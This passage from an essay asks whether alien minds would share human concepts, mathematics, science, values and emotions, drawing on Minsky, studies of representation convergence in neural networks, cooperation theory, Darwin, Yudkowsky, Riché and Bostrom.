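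Ćirković examines a bleaker possibility, taken from Karl Schroeder's science fiction novel *Permanence* (2002). Intelligence is an adaptation, and natural selection preserves an adaptation only while it is useful. A technological species that spreads to many worlds might become so well adapted to each that its descendants no longer need to solve new problems. Those who don't spend energy on thinking would then leave more offspring, and eventually all of them would live by instinct. One of Schroeder's characters compares them to crocodiles, which can outlast any human settlement in a swamp because they only need to swim and eat.

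Physics could become an instinct only if genes for doing it spread over many generations, and technology usually changes much faster than that. The novel's characters argue that our ancestors presumably had to think hard about how to throw a spear, whereas people now throw without thinking, so physics may one day become instinctive too. But they confuse habit with inheritance, since a pianist can play a familiar piece without thinking and the pianist's children still have to learn it.

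Ćirković sees other weaknesses. A civilisation that knew about the danger could set up several layers of safeguards, each a backup for the one before, and keep renewing them. He finds no clear reason why such a system couldn't last indefinitely. The argument also works best in stable surroundings. Mass extinctions kill even well-adapted species, and intelligence might then become useful again, as Drake suggested.

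If intelligence tends to fade, the minds that build civilisations would be a poor guide to what a search would find. Suppose a species thinks for a million years after building its first transmitter, and its unthinking descendants then keep transmitters running by instinct for another 99 million. An astronomer who picked up their signals at a random moment in that time would have a 1% chance of finding senders who understood them.

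## Whether other minds would share our concepts, mathematics and science

Even senders who understand their own signals might share few ideas with us. Minsky (1985), in *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, argued that we could still converse with extraterrestrials who wanted to cooperate, because they would think in ways similar to ours. His reasons were that every problem-solver has limited resources, which he thought would force it to use certain concepts ("economics"), and that any search through simple ideas keeps finding the same few ("sparseness").

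### Objects, goals and causes

According to Minsky, a mind needs the concept of a thing to manage space and what fills it, and the concept of a goal to manage its time. It also needs some idea of cause to work out which actions will achieve its goals.

Minsky argues that aliens would also perceive objects, in answer to an imagined critic who suggests they might perceive the world as a formless flow. A scene with 50 features has 2⁵⁰ possible combinations of features, which is more than a quadrillion. A creature that remembered each scene as a whole would practically never meet the same one twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. If it groups features that tend to stay together, it can recognise a familiar part of an unfamiliar scene.

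Minsky uses a similar argument to claim that other minds would think in terms of causes. When many features affect one another, the combinations multiply too fast to track, so a creature has to find a description in which each action mainly affects one part. It can then break a hard problem into easier ones. Minsky admits that he can't prove every intelligence must work like this, but he knows of no alternative as powerful.

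The argument is a good reason to expect other minds to think in terms of objects, but they might not pick out the same objects we do. For a dog, a scent trail may be as much an object as a chair is for us. Minsky also expected every intelligence to develop symbols for objects, causes and goals. Today's AI systems may have learned an equivalent of these symbols, just as they may have learned an equivalent of Merge, but we can't infer from Minsky's argument what form it would take.

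### The machines that count

Minsky's sparseness argument is that, for some ideas, anything similar is either identical or vastly more complicated. He concludes that a mind that evolves by trying simple things first will arrive at exactly those ideas.

His evidence comes from Turing machines, which the mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and is in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules specifies what the machine writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. With the right table and enough tape, it can do any calculation a modern computer can.

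Minsky and Bobrow surveyed the first few thousand of these Turing machines. Every one that did anything useful was counting, by repeatedly adding one symbol to a string. Minsky calls these A-machines and regards them as the seeds of arithmetic. He expects any machine that counts slightly differently to be so complicated that a brain would find many A-machines first. Watumull and Chomsky cite the survey in support of Merge.

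Arithmetic is also hard to alter. If you leave out the number 4, so that 2 + 2 = 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once arithmetic is consistent again, you have only renamed the old numbers. If you instead make 139 and 145 the same number, then 6 must equal 0, because they differ by 6, and 4 + 5 must equal 3.

In 1959 the logician Stanley Tennenbaum proved a theorem that supports Minsky here. Other number systems obey the usual axioms of arithmetic but also contain infinitely large numbers, and no computer program can do addition in any of them.

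Minsky calls his arguments "very weak". He works out only the example of arithmetic, and suspects that the same holds for objects, causes and goals. He accepts that sparseness must fail somewhere, because complicated things can have all kinds of variations. His arguments may also apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when creatures are still concerned with survival and control of their surroundings. Beings far beyond those stages might care about things we can't understand, although he hopes they would still keep track of space and time in ways we could recognise.

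### Simple on which machine, and for what?

A few thousand Turing machines is a very small sample. If each machine uses two symbols, there are 64 machines with one state, 20,736 with two and about 16.8 million with three. Slightly larger machines behave in much more varied ways, and one with only five states runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

The results also depend on the kind of machine. Stephen Wolfram reports in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* that simple programs very often behave in complex ways. His best-known examples are rows of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are only 256 such rules. Some just lengthen a row of black cells, much as Minsky's machines lengthen a string, but others produce nested triangles or patterns that look random. One of them, Rule 110, can carry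 out any computation. A search that began with these rules would find much more than counting.

Mathematicians have a result about how much the choice of machine matters. Let K_A(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x on machine A, and K_B(x) the same for machine B. If both machines can run any program, then

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c

where c is the length of a program that makes A imitate B. The value of c is the same for every x, so it hardly matters when the programs are millions of symbols long. But Minsky's argument is about very short programs. If c is 1,000, an idea that takes 10 symbols on one machine and an idea that takes 50 could easily change places on the other.

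Brains also differ from Turing machines in what they do easily. Most people recognise faces more easily than they do long division, while early computers were far better at division. Rats compare durations by their ratio, and exact counting may be no simpler for a nervous system than estimating. Speakers of Pirahã, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers, though they have the same kind of brain as mathematicians. Minsky could reply that he said only that an evolving intelligence would "eventually" find arithmetic.

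Which ideas are useful depends on a creature's needs, and Minsky concedes that whether two ideas are similar depends on what you want to use them for. He calls number systems in which 6 equals 0 useless for keeping track of real things, but we use a similar system to read a clock, where 12 equals 0 and five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Ordinary counting suits things that stay separate, but two raindrops can merge into one. A creature that lived among currents and clouds might have more use for continuous quantities than for counting.

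However, the builders of a radio telescope have to deal with separate parts and measure them accurately, so arithmetic is a good candidate for a concept that all civilisations share, even if some develop it late. Minsky has no comparable survey for the other concepts on his list.

### One universe, different sciences

Sagan and others expected humans and extraterrestrials to share physics too, because its laws are the same everywhere. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Extraterrestrial Science*, replies that science is an interaction between nature and the beings who study it, so it also depends on their bodies, societies and culture. He expects alien science to be as inaccessible to us as human science of the remote future. He also thinks intelligent species face substantial obstacles to developing science, so some may never develop any.

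Human history gives Rescher some support. Babylonian astronomers predicted planets' positions by arithmetic, while Greek astronomers used geometrical models made of circles. In modern physics, one can calculate a planet's orbit from forces, as Newton did, or from energies, using a method that Lagrange developed a century later. Both methods give the same orbit, and a species that knew only Lagrange's might never have developed the concept of force.

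But translation between them is possible, and the need to make things work limits how far two sciences can differ. For example, the smallest angle a radio dish can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the dish's diameter. At a wavelength of 21 centimetres, a dish 100 metres across can resolve about 0.0021 radians, or an eighth of a degree. Engineers on another planet would use other units and perhaps other concepts, but if their rule predicted a very different angle, their telescope would not perform as they expected.

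They might know such rules without having theories to explain them. In *Do aliens do physics?*, the physicist Daniel Whiteson (2026) suggests that alien technology could arise without theoretical understanding, and that aliens might understand time and causality differently. In *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, Whiteson and Warner question whether a technologically advanced species would do science at all. People built steam engines for more than a century before they had a theory of heat engines. Radio fits this pattern less well, because Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the 1880s to test James Clerk Maxwell's theory. But the inventor David Hughes had already picked up radio waves by accident in 1879, and radio astronomy began when Karl Jansky was looking for the source of static on telephone links. Technology can therefore develop without much theory, though probably slowly.

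Wolfram separates intelligence from human concerns even more sharply. He proposes that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as those in a brain. By that standard, a storm is intelligent, but we have no obvious way to attribute purposes to it. He concludes that alien intelligence is all around us, and that we don't recognise it because it isn't like ours.

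Minsky uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve new and difficult problems, so he would not call a storm intelligent. He denies that corals are intelligent for the same reason, although they build on a larger scale than the pyramid builders did. Storms don't build radio telescopes, so they are not a counterexample to any claim about civilisations. But Wolfram's proposal does show that we would learn little about a mind from knowing only that it computes.

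Wolfram also thinks that other observers might find other laws of physics. In his speculative theory, the laws we know follow from two facts about us: we believe we persist through time, and we can do only a limited amount of computation. An observer without these features might never experience continuous space. But any species that spends years building a telescope presumably has limited computing ability and expects to persist until the telescope is finished. If Wolfram is right, such a species should find much the same basic laws as we have.

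### Do artificial networks converge?

Artificial neural networks offer a second sample of systems that learn about the world. A network is a computer program with very many adjustable values, which training gradually corrects. Internally, it turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Two networks can use different numbers for the same picture, so researchers compare which items each network represents similarly.

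In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared model of reality, even when they have different designs and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences would likewise be different shadows of one world.

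To test this, Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision networks and the captions to language networks. For each image they listed the ten nearest other images in a vision network, and for its caption the ten nearest other captions in a language network. The score is the average share of images on the first list whose captions are on the second. Two unrelated networks would score about 0.01. More capable language networks scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

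Huh and colleagues' explanation resembles Minsky's sparseness principle. They argue that few representations work well for many tasks at once, so networks that can do many tasks have fewer ways to differ. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were indeed more alike. Huh and colleagues also argue that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that networks tend to favour simple solutions.

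They also prove that convergence would happen in an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. After perfect training, the similarity between their representations is, apart from a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If each occurs 1% of the time and they occur together 0.5% of the time, the ratio is 0.005/0.0001 = 50, and the network places them close to each other. Now suppose every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for descriptions, so a vision network and a language network end up with the same similarities.

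Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond so exactly. No picture clearly conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. The proof also covers only networks that observe the same events, and extraterrestrials may observe different ones. Smoke often accompanies fire on Earth, but creatures in an ocean under ice would meet neither. Their concepts would reflect what occurs together in that ocean, even if they learned in the ideal way.

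### What later tests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size can inflate its measured similarity to other networks. Some measures give unrelated networks a score well above zero if their representations are long lists of numbers and the sample is small. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues estimated these effects by shuffling the captions so they no longer matched the images, and then corrected the scores.

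The correction greatly changed the results for measures of overall similarity. With one of these measures, centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between a language network's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

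In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that the agreement extends beyond neighbours. They compared 12 language networks with 17 vision networks, giving 204 pairs. For each network they drew the shortest set of links connecting all the items, then counted how many links each pair of networks shared. Every pair shared more links than chance would predict, and more capable networks generally shared more.

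Next, You and colleagues gave less credit for a shared neighbour if the two networks put it at different distances. When a 10% difference in distance removed about 60% of the credit, scores fell to 39% of their original level. When a 1% difference removed that much, they fell to 6%. Some fall was inevitable, but the advantage of more capable networks also shrank. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that the idealised proof predicts matching distances, whereas the original test measured only shared neighbours.

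A larger sample weakens even the evidence for shared neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be another car only because nothing closer is available. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The nearest neighbour might then be a car in the same pose for a vision network, but a caption about the same model of car for a language network. For one such pair of networks, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the size of the collection can't explain the whole fall.

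When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, agreement between vision and language networks stayed stable. So the networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Gröger and colleagues and You and colleagues both used the original 1,024 pairs, so the shared neighbours they found may reflect broad categories too.

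Koepke and colleagues compare the networks to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as each animal perceives it. A tick's consists largely of warmth, and a bat's of echoes. If a vision network and a language network differ this much after training on material from one planet, we should not expect the detailed concepts of two species from different planets to match.

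Networks with similar representations may also use them differently. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each network at the first layer where they could predict better than chance whether its answer would be right. Average similarity on CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Untrained networks with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the similarity seems to come from shared design rather than from training. Gröger and colleagues' criticism of CKA applies to these figures, so their exact size is uncertain.

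The models were also more alike on problems most of them failed than on problems most of them solved, except in mathematics, where similarity was 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so networks that succeed have to work in similar ways. Minsky would have expected that, but Usama and Chang thought of the explanation after seeing the result and say it needs independent testing.

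Some critics accept that representations are similar but question what this shows. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) rejects the claim that the similarity reveals a deeper reality, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the similarity may come from spurious correlations.

### Networks that learn from humans

The networks are not independent of human minds. Language models learn from sentences that people wrote, using categories that people already had. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text develop concepts that match human judgements and patterns of brain activity. This shows that human writing contains enough information to recover human concepts, but it doesn't show that every learner would arrive at them. The match with brains is also in dispute,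 according to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026).

Pictures also reflect human interests, though less obviously than text does, because people decide what to photograph and take far more pictures of faces than of soil. The colours in pictures depend on human vision too. Huh and colleagues found that networks trained on text arrange colours roughly as human perception does, and so do statistics from images. Ordinary cameras record red, green and blue because human eyes have three types of colour receptor, so their pictures leave out many of the colours that a bird with ultraviolet vision can see.

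Researchers also choose which designs to keep. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that many developers want systems that reason and perform like humans, and that this preference could make networks converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) states that today's large models cannot be trained on completely independent data. It argues that comparing vision with language reduces the overlap, but it leaves open how to separate the effects of shared data from those of a shared world. The 204 pairs in You et al. came from 29 networks. By the formula for pupils from the same school, 29 networks with a correlation of 0.5 would count as fewer than two independent cases.

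Systems that learn without human examples are better evidence. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, knowing only the rules, and rediscovered many openings that human players use. This suggests that any strong player, human or not, can discover some of the same good ideas in chess, though humans invented the game. A closer test for extraterrestrial concepts would be to train networks on data that no human had selected, such as continuous sonar recordings from the deep sea, and see which categories they formed.

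### Brain designs that recur in machines

Machines can resemble brains in design as well as in concepts. In *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, Solé and Seoane (2022) attribute this partly to engineers copying biology and partly to convergence. Only the convergent cases are much evidence about brains on other planets.

Artificial neurons were mostly copied from biological ones. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a simplified nerve cell that gives some inputs more weight than others, adds them up, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. They showed that such units can form any logic circuit, and modern neural networks descend from their work. But thresholds are not unique to neurons, since genes that switch one another on and off inside a cell often respond in a similar way.

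Edge detection is better evidence of convergence. Early stages of the visual system respond to edges and to bars of light at particular angles, and later stages combine these into shapes and objects. Engineers chose the layered structure of many artificial vision networks, but edge detectors often emerge in training without anyone specifying them. Solé and Seoane cite an analysis of natural images in which edge-detecting filters picked out the simplest and most prominent features. Creatures on any planet with light and solid objects would probably benefit from detecting edges.

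Brains and computer chips also follow a similar pattern of wiring, known as Rent's rule. If a block contains N elements, the number of connections between it and the rest of the system is

C = k × Nᵖ

where k is the average number of connections per element. In both brains and chips, p is about 0.8, so a block ten times as large has only about six times as many outside connections. The chip designers weren't imitating brains. They had to fit a great deal of wiring into a small space, as brains do, and that problem would exist on other planets.

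Solé and Seoane suspect that the range of possible minds is narrow. They compare minds to malformed embryos, which the biologist Pere Alberch showed fall into a limited number of types even though natural selection never favoured them. But the writer Kevin Kelly expects engineers to create "artificial aliens" whose ways of thinking are very different from any that have evolved.

The recurring designs don't settle that disagreement, because they barely constrain which concepts a mind forms. A layered network will form edge detectors whether engineers train it to sort galaxies or to read handwriting.

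## Whether their values and emotions would resemble ours

A creature could have accurate concepts of food, danger and offspring without caring about any of them, but it would leave few descendants. Every ancestor of an evolved animal found energy and survived long enough to reproduce. Drives for food, safety and reproduction are therefore the safest prediction about what members of another civilisation would want, at least when it began.

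An animal that learns needs internal signals that make it repeat what helped it and stop doing what harmed it. Pleasure and pain do this in humans, and signals with the same function should evolve in other learning animals, whether or not those animals feel anything. Warnings would probably be stronger than rewards, because an animal can often find another meal after missing one but may die if it ignores a predator.

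Even these basic drives can take unfamiliar forms. Selection favours survival only as far as it helps an animal pass on its genes. In many species of octopus, the mother stops eating while she guards her only batch of eggs, and dies at about the time they hatch. A cod releases millions of eggs and looks after none of them. If something like an octopus founded a civilisation, its members might fear death before they bred and hardly mind it afterwards. Something like a cod might feel no special attachment to its own young, although a civilisation would still need someone to teach them.

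In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the psychologists Todd and Miller (2017) expect alien minds to be patchworks of reused parts, like ours, with some of the same quirks. They think evolution reused the mechanisms for finding food, first to find mates and then to find ideas. Food, shelter and mates usually come in patches, so an animal has to keep deciding whether to stay or look elsewhere. It does best if it leaves once the patch yields less than it could get on average by moving on, allowing for the time and energy spent travelling. People seem to search their memories in a similar way. Asked to name as many animals as they can in three minutes, they might list several big cats and then switch to farm animals. Aliens whose minds evolved this way might hoard ideas as if they were food, even though an idea can keep its value when shared.

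They also expect any intelligent alien to feel some disgust at sources of infection, because parasites evolve wherever there is life. This argument is good, though what counts as disgusting would depend on the species. Vultures, for example, eat rotting meat. In humans, disgust extends to unsuitable sexual partners and to liars and cheats. Disgust at liars is much less certain to evolve elsewhere, because it reflects the history of one lineage. Another species could punish cheats without finding them revolting.

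Third, Todd and Miller predict that most intelligent aliens will be choosy about their mates and attracted to intelligence. Dornhaus took Miller's theory of the human brain as a reason to doubt that intelligence like ours would evolve twice. Todd and Miller draw nearly the opposite conclusion from it, that sexual selection may drive the evolution of intelligence on many worlds. They would be right only if animals choosing mates often preferred intelligence to other ornaments.

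### How cooperation evolves

We can't infer from any of these drives how a creature will treat others. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) defines a cooperator as someone who gives up something to benefit another individual. A defector gives up nothing. A population of only cooperators does better than one of only defectors, but in a mixed population the defectors do better and gradually replace the cooperators. Cooperation can evolve only if something counteracts this, and Nowak describes five mechanisms that can.

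One of them is kinship. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives may carry it too. According to Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, selection favours helping when

r × b > c

where r is relatedness, the probability that the two share a gene by descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane anticipated the rule when he said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. Strictly, these are the numbers at which he would break even, since 2 × 1/2 and 8 × 1/8 both equal one Haldane. Three brothers would be worth it.

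The other four routes don't require the giver and receiver to be related. The table lists Nowak's condition for each route and what that condition requires when helping lowers the giver's fitness by 1 and raises the receiver's by 4.

| Route | Condition | If c = 1 and b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | r > c/b | The two are closer relatives than half-siblings |
| Direct reciprocity: help those who help you | w > c/b | The chance of another encounter is above 25% |
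| Indirect reciprocity: help those with a good reputation | q > c/b | The chance of knowing someone's reputation is above 25% |
| Network reciprocity: cooperators cluster together | b/c > k | Individuals have fewer than 4 neighbours on average |
| Group selection: cooperative groups grow and split faster | b/c > 1 + n/m | The maximum group size, n, is less than 3 times the number of groups, m |

None of the conditions involves DNA, brains or bodies, so they should apply on any planet where individuals reproduce and compete. Nowak thinks indirect reciprocity is especially important in humans. It requires a good memory, as well as language for the gossip that spreads reputations, so he suggests it helped drive the evolution of human intelligence and morality. Since a civilisation needs large-scale cooperation, its members probably care about something like reputation, unless they are all close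 relatives.

A game called the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how direct reciprocity works. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting earns a player more points whatever the other player does.

Now suppose that after each round there is a chance w of another, and that both players use permanent retaliation. They cooperate until the other defects, and from then on they always defect. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

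3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

A player who defects at once gets 5, followed by 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 / (1 − w) ≥ 5 + w / (1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. If w is 0.9, cooperating brings 30 points and defecting 14, while if w is 0.2, cooperating brings 3.75 and defecting 5.25.

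The players can cooperate without liking each other or even belonging to the same species, but they need to be unsure when the game will end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that if two perfectly rational players both know which round is the last, they will defect in it because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Since nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, they will defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

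### Many different norms are stable

Evolution may not lead every civilisation to fairness, because the threat of permanent retaliation can enforce many other arrangements. With a 0.9 chance of another round, two players could settle on a rule that one always cooperates while the other defects in every third round. On average, the first gets 2 points a round and the second about 3.7. The first player is exploited, but rebelling would bring permanent defection and only 1 point a round, so the arrangement is stable. Equal cooperation and permanent hostility are also stable.

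Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any fraction between 0 and 1 there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in that fraction of rounds. In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Rasmusen (1992) shows that over a limited stretch of an endlessly repeated game, even a stricter kind of equilibrium imposes "virtually no restrictions on observable behavior". So the theory predicts that social creatures will have norms, but gives very little indication of what those norms will be.

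Selection might favour some stable norms over others. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, modelled a population in which individuals decide whom to help by reputation, and found that one simple norm evolved. Under it, people earn a good reputation by helping those who have one or refusing to help those who don't, and a bad reputation by doing the reverse. This is some evidence that reputation systems on different planets would work alike. However, the norm doesn't specify what counts as help or who counts as a member of the group, and moral codes often differ on these points.

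A strategy's success also depends on the strategies it competes against. Tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, won both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. When other researchers closely replicated the tournament some 25 years later with new entrants, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty.

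How a species treats outsiders may depend on who its ancestors fought. In Cato Unbound's *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology* (2014), the anthropologist Jerome Barkow imagines a species that evolved intelligence through killing and being killed by a rival species, rather than through competition among its own bands. Its members might be automatically hostile to every other intelligent species and regard peace with aliens as insane. They could still be loyal and generous to one another, which would make them more dangerous.

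The essay *Alien Axiology* argues that intelligent species everywhere tend towards cooperation with each other, because a species that abuses weaker ones invites a stronger one to do the same to it. This would deter abuse only if the stronger species found out and treated its neighbours according to how they had treated others. If the stronger species is millions of years away, or attacks everyone regardless, the abuser loses nothing by being cruel.

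### Darwin's bees and humans in costume

Charles Darwin recognised in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that a social animal could have a conscience without having ours. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Worker bees drive the males out of the hive when the mating season is over. By then a male eats food but brings almost no benefit, so Hamilton's rule no longer favours keeping him, even if he is a brother.

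Darwin thought that intelligent bees would still have some sense of right and wrong. They would feel a sense of duty and presumably guilt when they neglected it, and a bee who spared a brother she believed she should kill might be ashamed of her weakness. Humans could understand these feelings quite well and still be horrified by what the bees considered right.

Emotions are even easier to project onto others than moral rules. In *Humans in Funny Suits*, Yudkowsky warns that an alien made of pure crystal is still a human in costume if she thinks like a modern English speaker. He observes that joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise seem to occur in every known culture, with the same facial expressions. Some psychologists doubt that the expressions are uniform. Even if they are, humans share these emotions and expressions through common descent, so the similarity is not evidence that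 a separately evolved species would have them.

Yudkowsky imagines an alien watching the Marx Brothers with no idea why anyone would want to. Funnier jokes wouldn't help, because the alien has no sense of humour. Similarly, humans have never "antled", a word he made up for something that aliens do and we can't imagine.

Some emotions are more likely than others to evolve elsewhere. Something like fear seems very likely, because any animal with enemies needs a state that interrupts its other activities and prepares it to escape. Anger makes people retaliate even when doing so harms them, and the threat of retaliation helps keep cooperation stable, so an equivalent would often be useful. But retaliation doesn't require anger. Some plants trade sugar for minerals with the fungi on their roots, and each side sends more to partners that deliver more, presumably without feeling anger. Biologists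 don't agree on a function for humour, so there is little reason to expect it elsewhere.

Yudkowsky also denies that any value could be universal among all possible minds. He may well be right, but the minds that evolve and build civilisations are a much smaller set, and most of them could still care about their offspring or their reputation.

### Do successive competitions narrow values?

Maxime Riché, who studies how much humanity's survival matters to the long-term future, argues that the set which matters is smaller still. He considers only civilisations that spread through space, and gives more weight to those that take more resources. In his account, their values are the product of a series of competitions in which the winner takes nearly everything:

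- One kind of chemistry, probably carbon and water, produces most civilisations.
- Planets of a suitable size and climate produce them soonest.
- One species dominates each planet.
- Some regions have better farmland, energy and trade routes.
- Some countries have more productive economies.
- Some companies gain control of the most capital and computing power.
- A few individuals shape the first superintelligent AI, and through it the civilisation's future.

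Riché adds that evolution and economics push all societies towards some of the same solutions, such as trade, property and punishment for freeloaders. Disasters also remove some civilisations, especially those that cooperate badly. He claims that the survivors' values vary less than people assume, but not that they match ours exactly.

Riché assumes by default that a space-faring civilisation descended from humans would produce about as much value from its resources as any other. He thinks we know too little about the distant future to depart from this assumption unless humans turn out to be very unusual. He also estimates that if humans died out, other civilisations would eventually take more than 84% of the resources that our descendants would have used. If those civilisations used the resources equally well, preventing human extinction would be less valuable than it seems, compared with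 making sure that AI has good aims.

Riché presents only the case in favour. One problem with it is that competitions select for whatever helps to win, such as patience, organisation and technical skill, and these are useful for almost any purpose. A species that wants to fill the galaxy with happy children would need similar rockets to one that wants to fill it with monuments. The series of competitions could therefore make civilisations very similar in ability while leaving their ultimate aims as varied as before.

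It could even make them more different. Suppose that people vary in how much they care about something that has no effect on who wins, such as the welfare of animals. If n people drawn at random shape a civilisation, their average typically differs from the average for the whole species by about

σ / √n

where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Riché suggests that ten people might shape our future, or 10,000. The typical difference is about 0.32σ with ten and 0.01σ with 10,000. Real winners are not a random sample, but the competitions don't select them for their views on animals, so concentrating power in fewer hands leaves more to luck.

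The later competitions also look a lot like recent human history. A civilisation of termite-like colonies might have no countries, technology companies or rich founders. If competition does narrow values, it may narrow them towards something we would dislike. A civilisation that takes everything it can reach ends up with more resources than one that stops when it has enough, so weighting civilisations by their resources favours greedy ones.

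The default assumption depends on who is judging. If nothing distinguishes humans from other civilisations, a neutral judge should expect the same from each. But someone who judges by human values has a reason to favour our descendants, because they are more likely than strangers to inherit those values. Similarly, a composer who loves fugues should expect more of them from her own pupils than from randomly chosen musicians, even if her pupils have only average talent. Even equal expectations wouldn't imply similar values, because two civilisations can look equally promising in advance and still turn out very different.

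### Would reflection lead to the same conclusions?

Creatures that can reason may revise the values that evolution gave them. Some philosophers and writers on the long-term future think that minds with different initial values would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. They point out that people often change their moral views after hearing an argument and later see the change as an improvement. Many people would also rather give power to someone who will think hard about what is right than to someone who merely shares their current opinions. If reflection leads humans to agree, the simplest explanation may be that it does the same for minds in general, since otherwise humans would have to be special in some way.

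But humans are all closely related. We inherited the same emotions, and most philosophers have read one another's books. Agreement among humans could therefore depend on shared inheritance, as the sticklebacks' loss of armour did. It is also far from clear that humans would eventually agree, and some of the agreement so far may be conformity.

Reflection might also produce agreement about rules but not about aims. One species might care above all about coral reefs and another about silence. Both could work out that theft and broken promises make a society less effective, and adopt similar laws against them, but they would still want to do completely different things with a new planet.

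People usually test a moral principle against their judgements about particular cases, and evolution has influenced those judgements. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that this influence is so pervasive that it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched moral truths that exist independently of us. Darwin's bees could reason as carefully as any human philosopher, but they would test their principles against the firm conviction that brothers ought to die, so they might reject any principle that condemned killing them.

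Peter Singer gives a reason for more optimism in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). People probably began to count for practical purposes, but counting led to mathematics that has no obvious survival value. Singer argues that creatures that start by justifying their actions to their own group may similarly find no good reason to exclude outsiders, and end up giving equal weight to everyone's interests.

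This could happen on other planets, since any society that settles disputes by argument has to give reasons that others can accept. But the principle of giving everyone's interests equal weight leaves open who has interests. A bee might accept the principle and still think that the colony has interests while a single bee has none, much as we think that a person has interests and a liver cell doesn't. Two species could also agree about who has interests but disagree about what is good for them.

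### The cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested another way advanced civilisations might come to share norms. He calls the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale the "cosmic host". If the universe is very large or infinite, such beings probably exist somewhere. They could also include anyone running a simulation we live in, or the gods of religious traditions. Bostrom thinks they may want others to follow certain norms even in places they don't control. If so, humans would have prudential and perhaps moral reasons to comply, and superintelligent AI might be better than us at working out what the norms are.

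The distances between civilisations make ordinary reciprocity difficult. If two civilisations are 1,000 light years apart, each has to wait 2,000 years for a reply. Suppose each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of collapsing in any given year. The chance that both survive the wait is 0.9995⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 14%, far below the 50% needed to keep cooperation stable in the game above. Civilisations that last for millions of years would have much better odds, and so would close neighbours.

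Bostrom also considers coordination without contact. Two civilisations that think in similar ways might each work out what the other would choose and act accordingly, as identical twins in separate rooms might pick the same number. This works only if they already reason alike, so it can't be evidence that their minds are similar.

There are other reasons for doubt. Advanced civilisations may prefer to hide, or have no interest in what happens elsewhere. If one is far stronger than the rest, it can give orders that would be prudent but not moral to obey. Bostrom allows that members of the host might be in conflict. Even if they agreed on norms, they wouldn't necessarily share values, just as two countries can keep a treaty for centuries while each despises the other's values.

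### What doesn't carry over to designed minds

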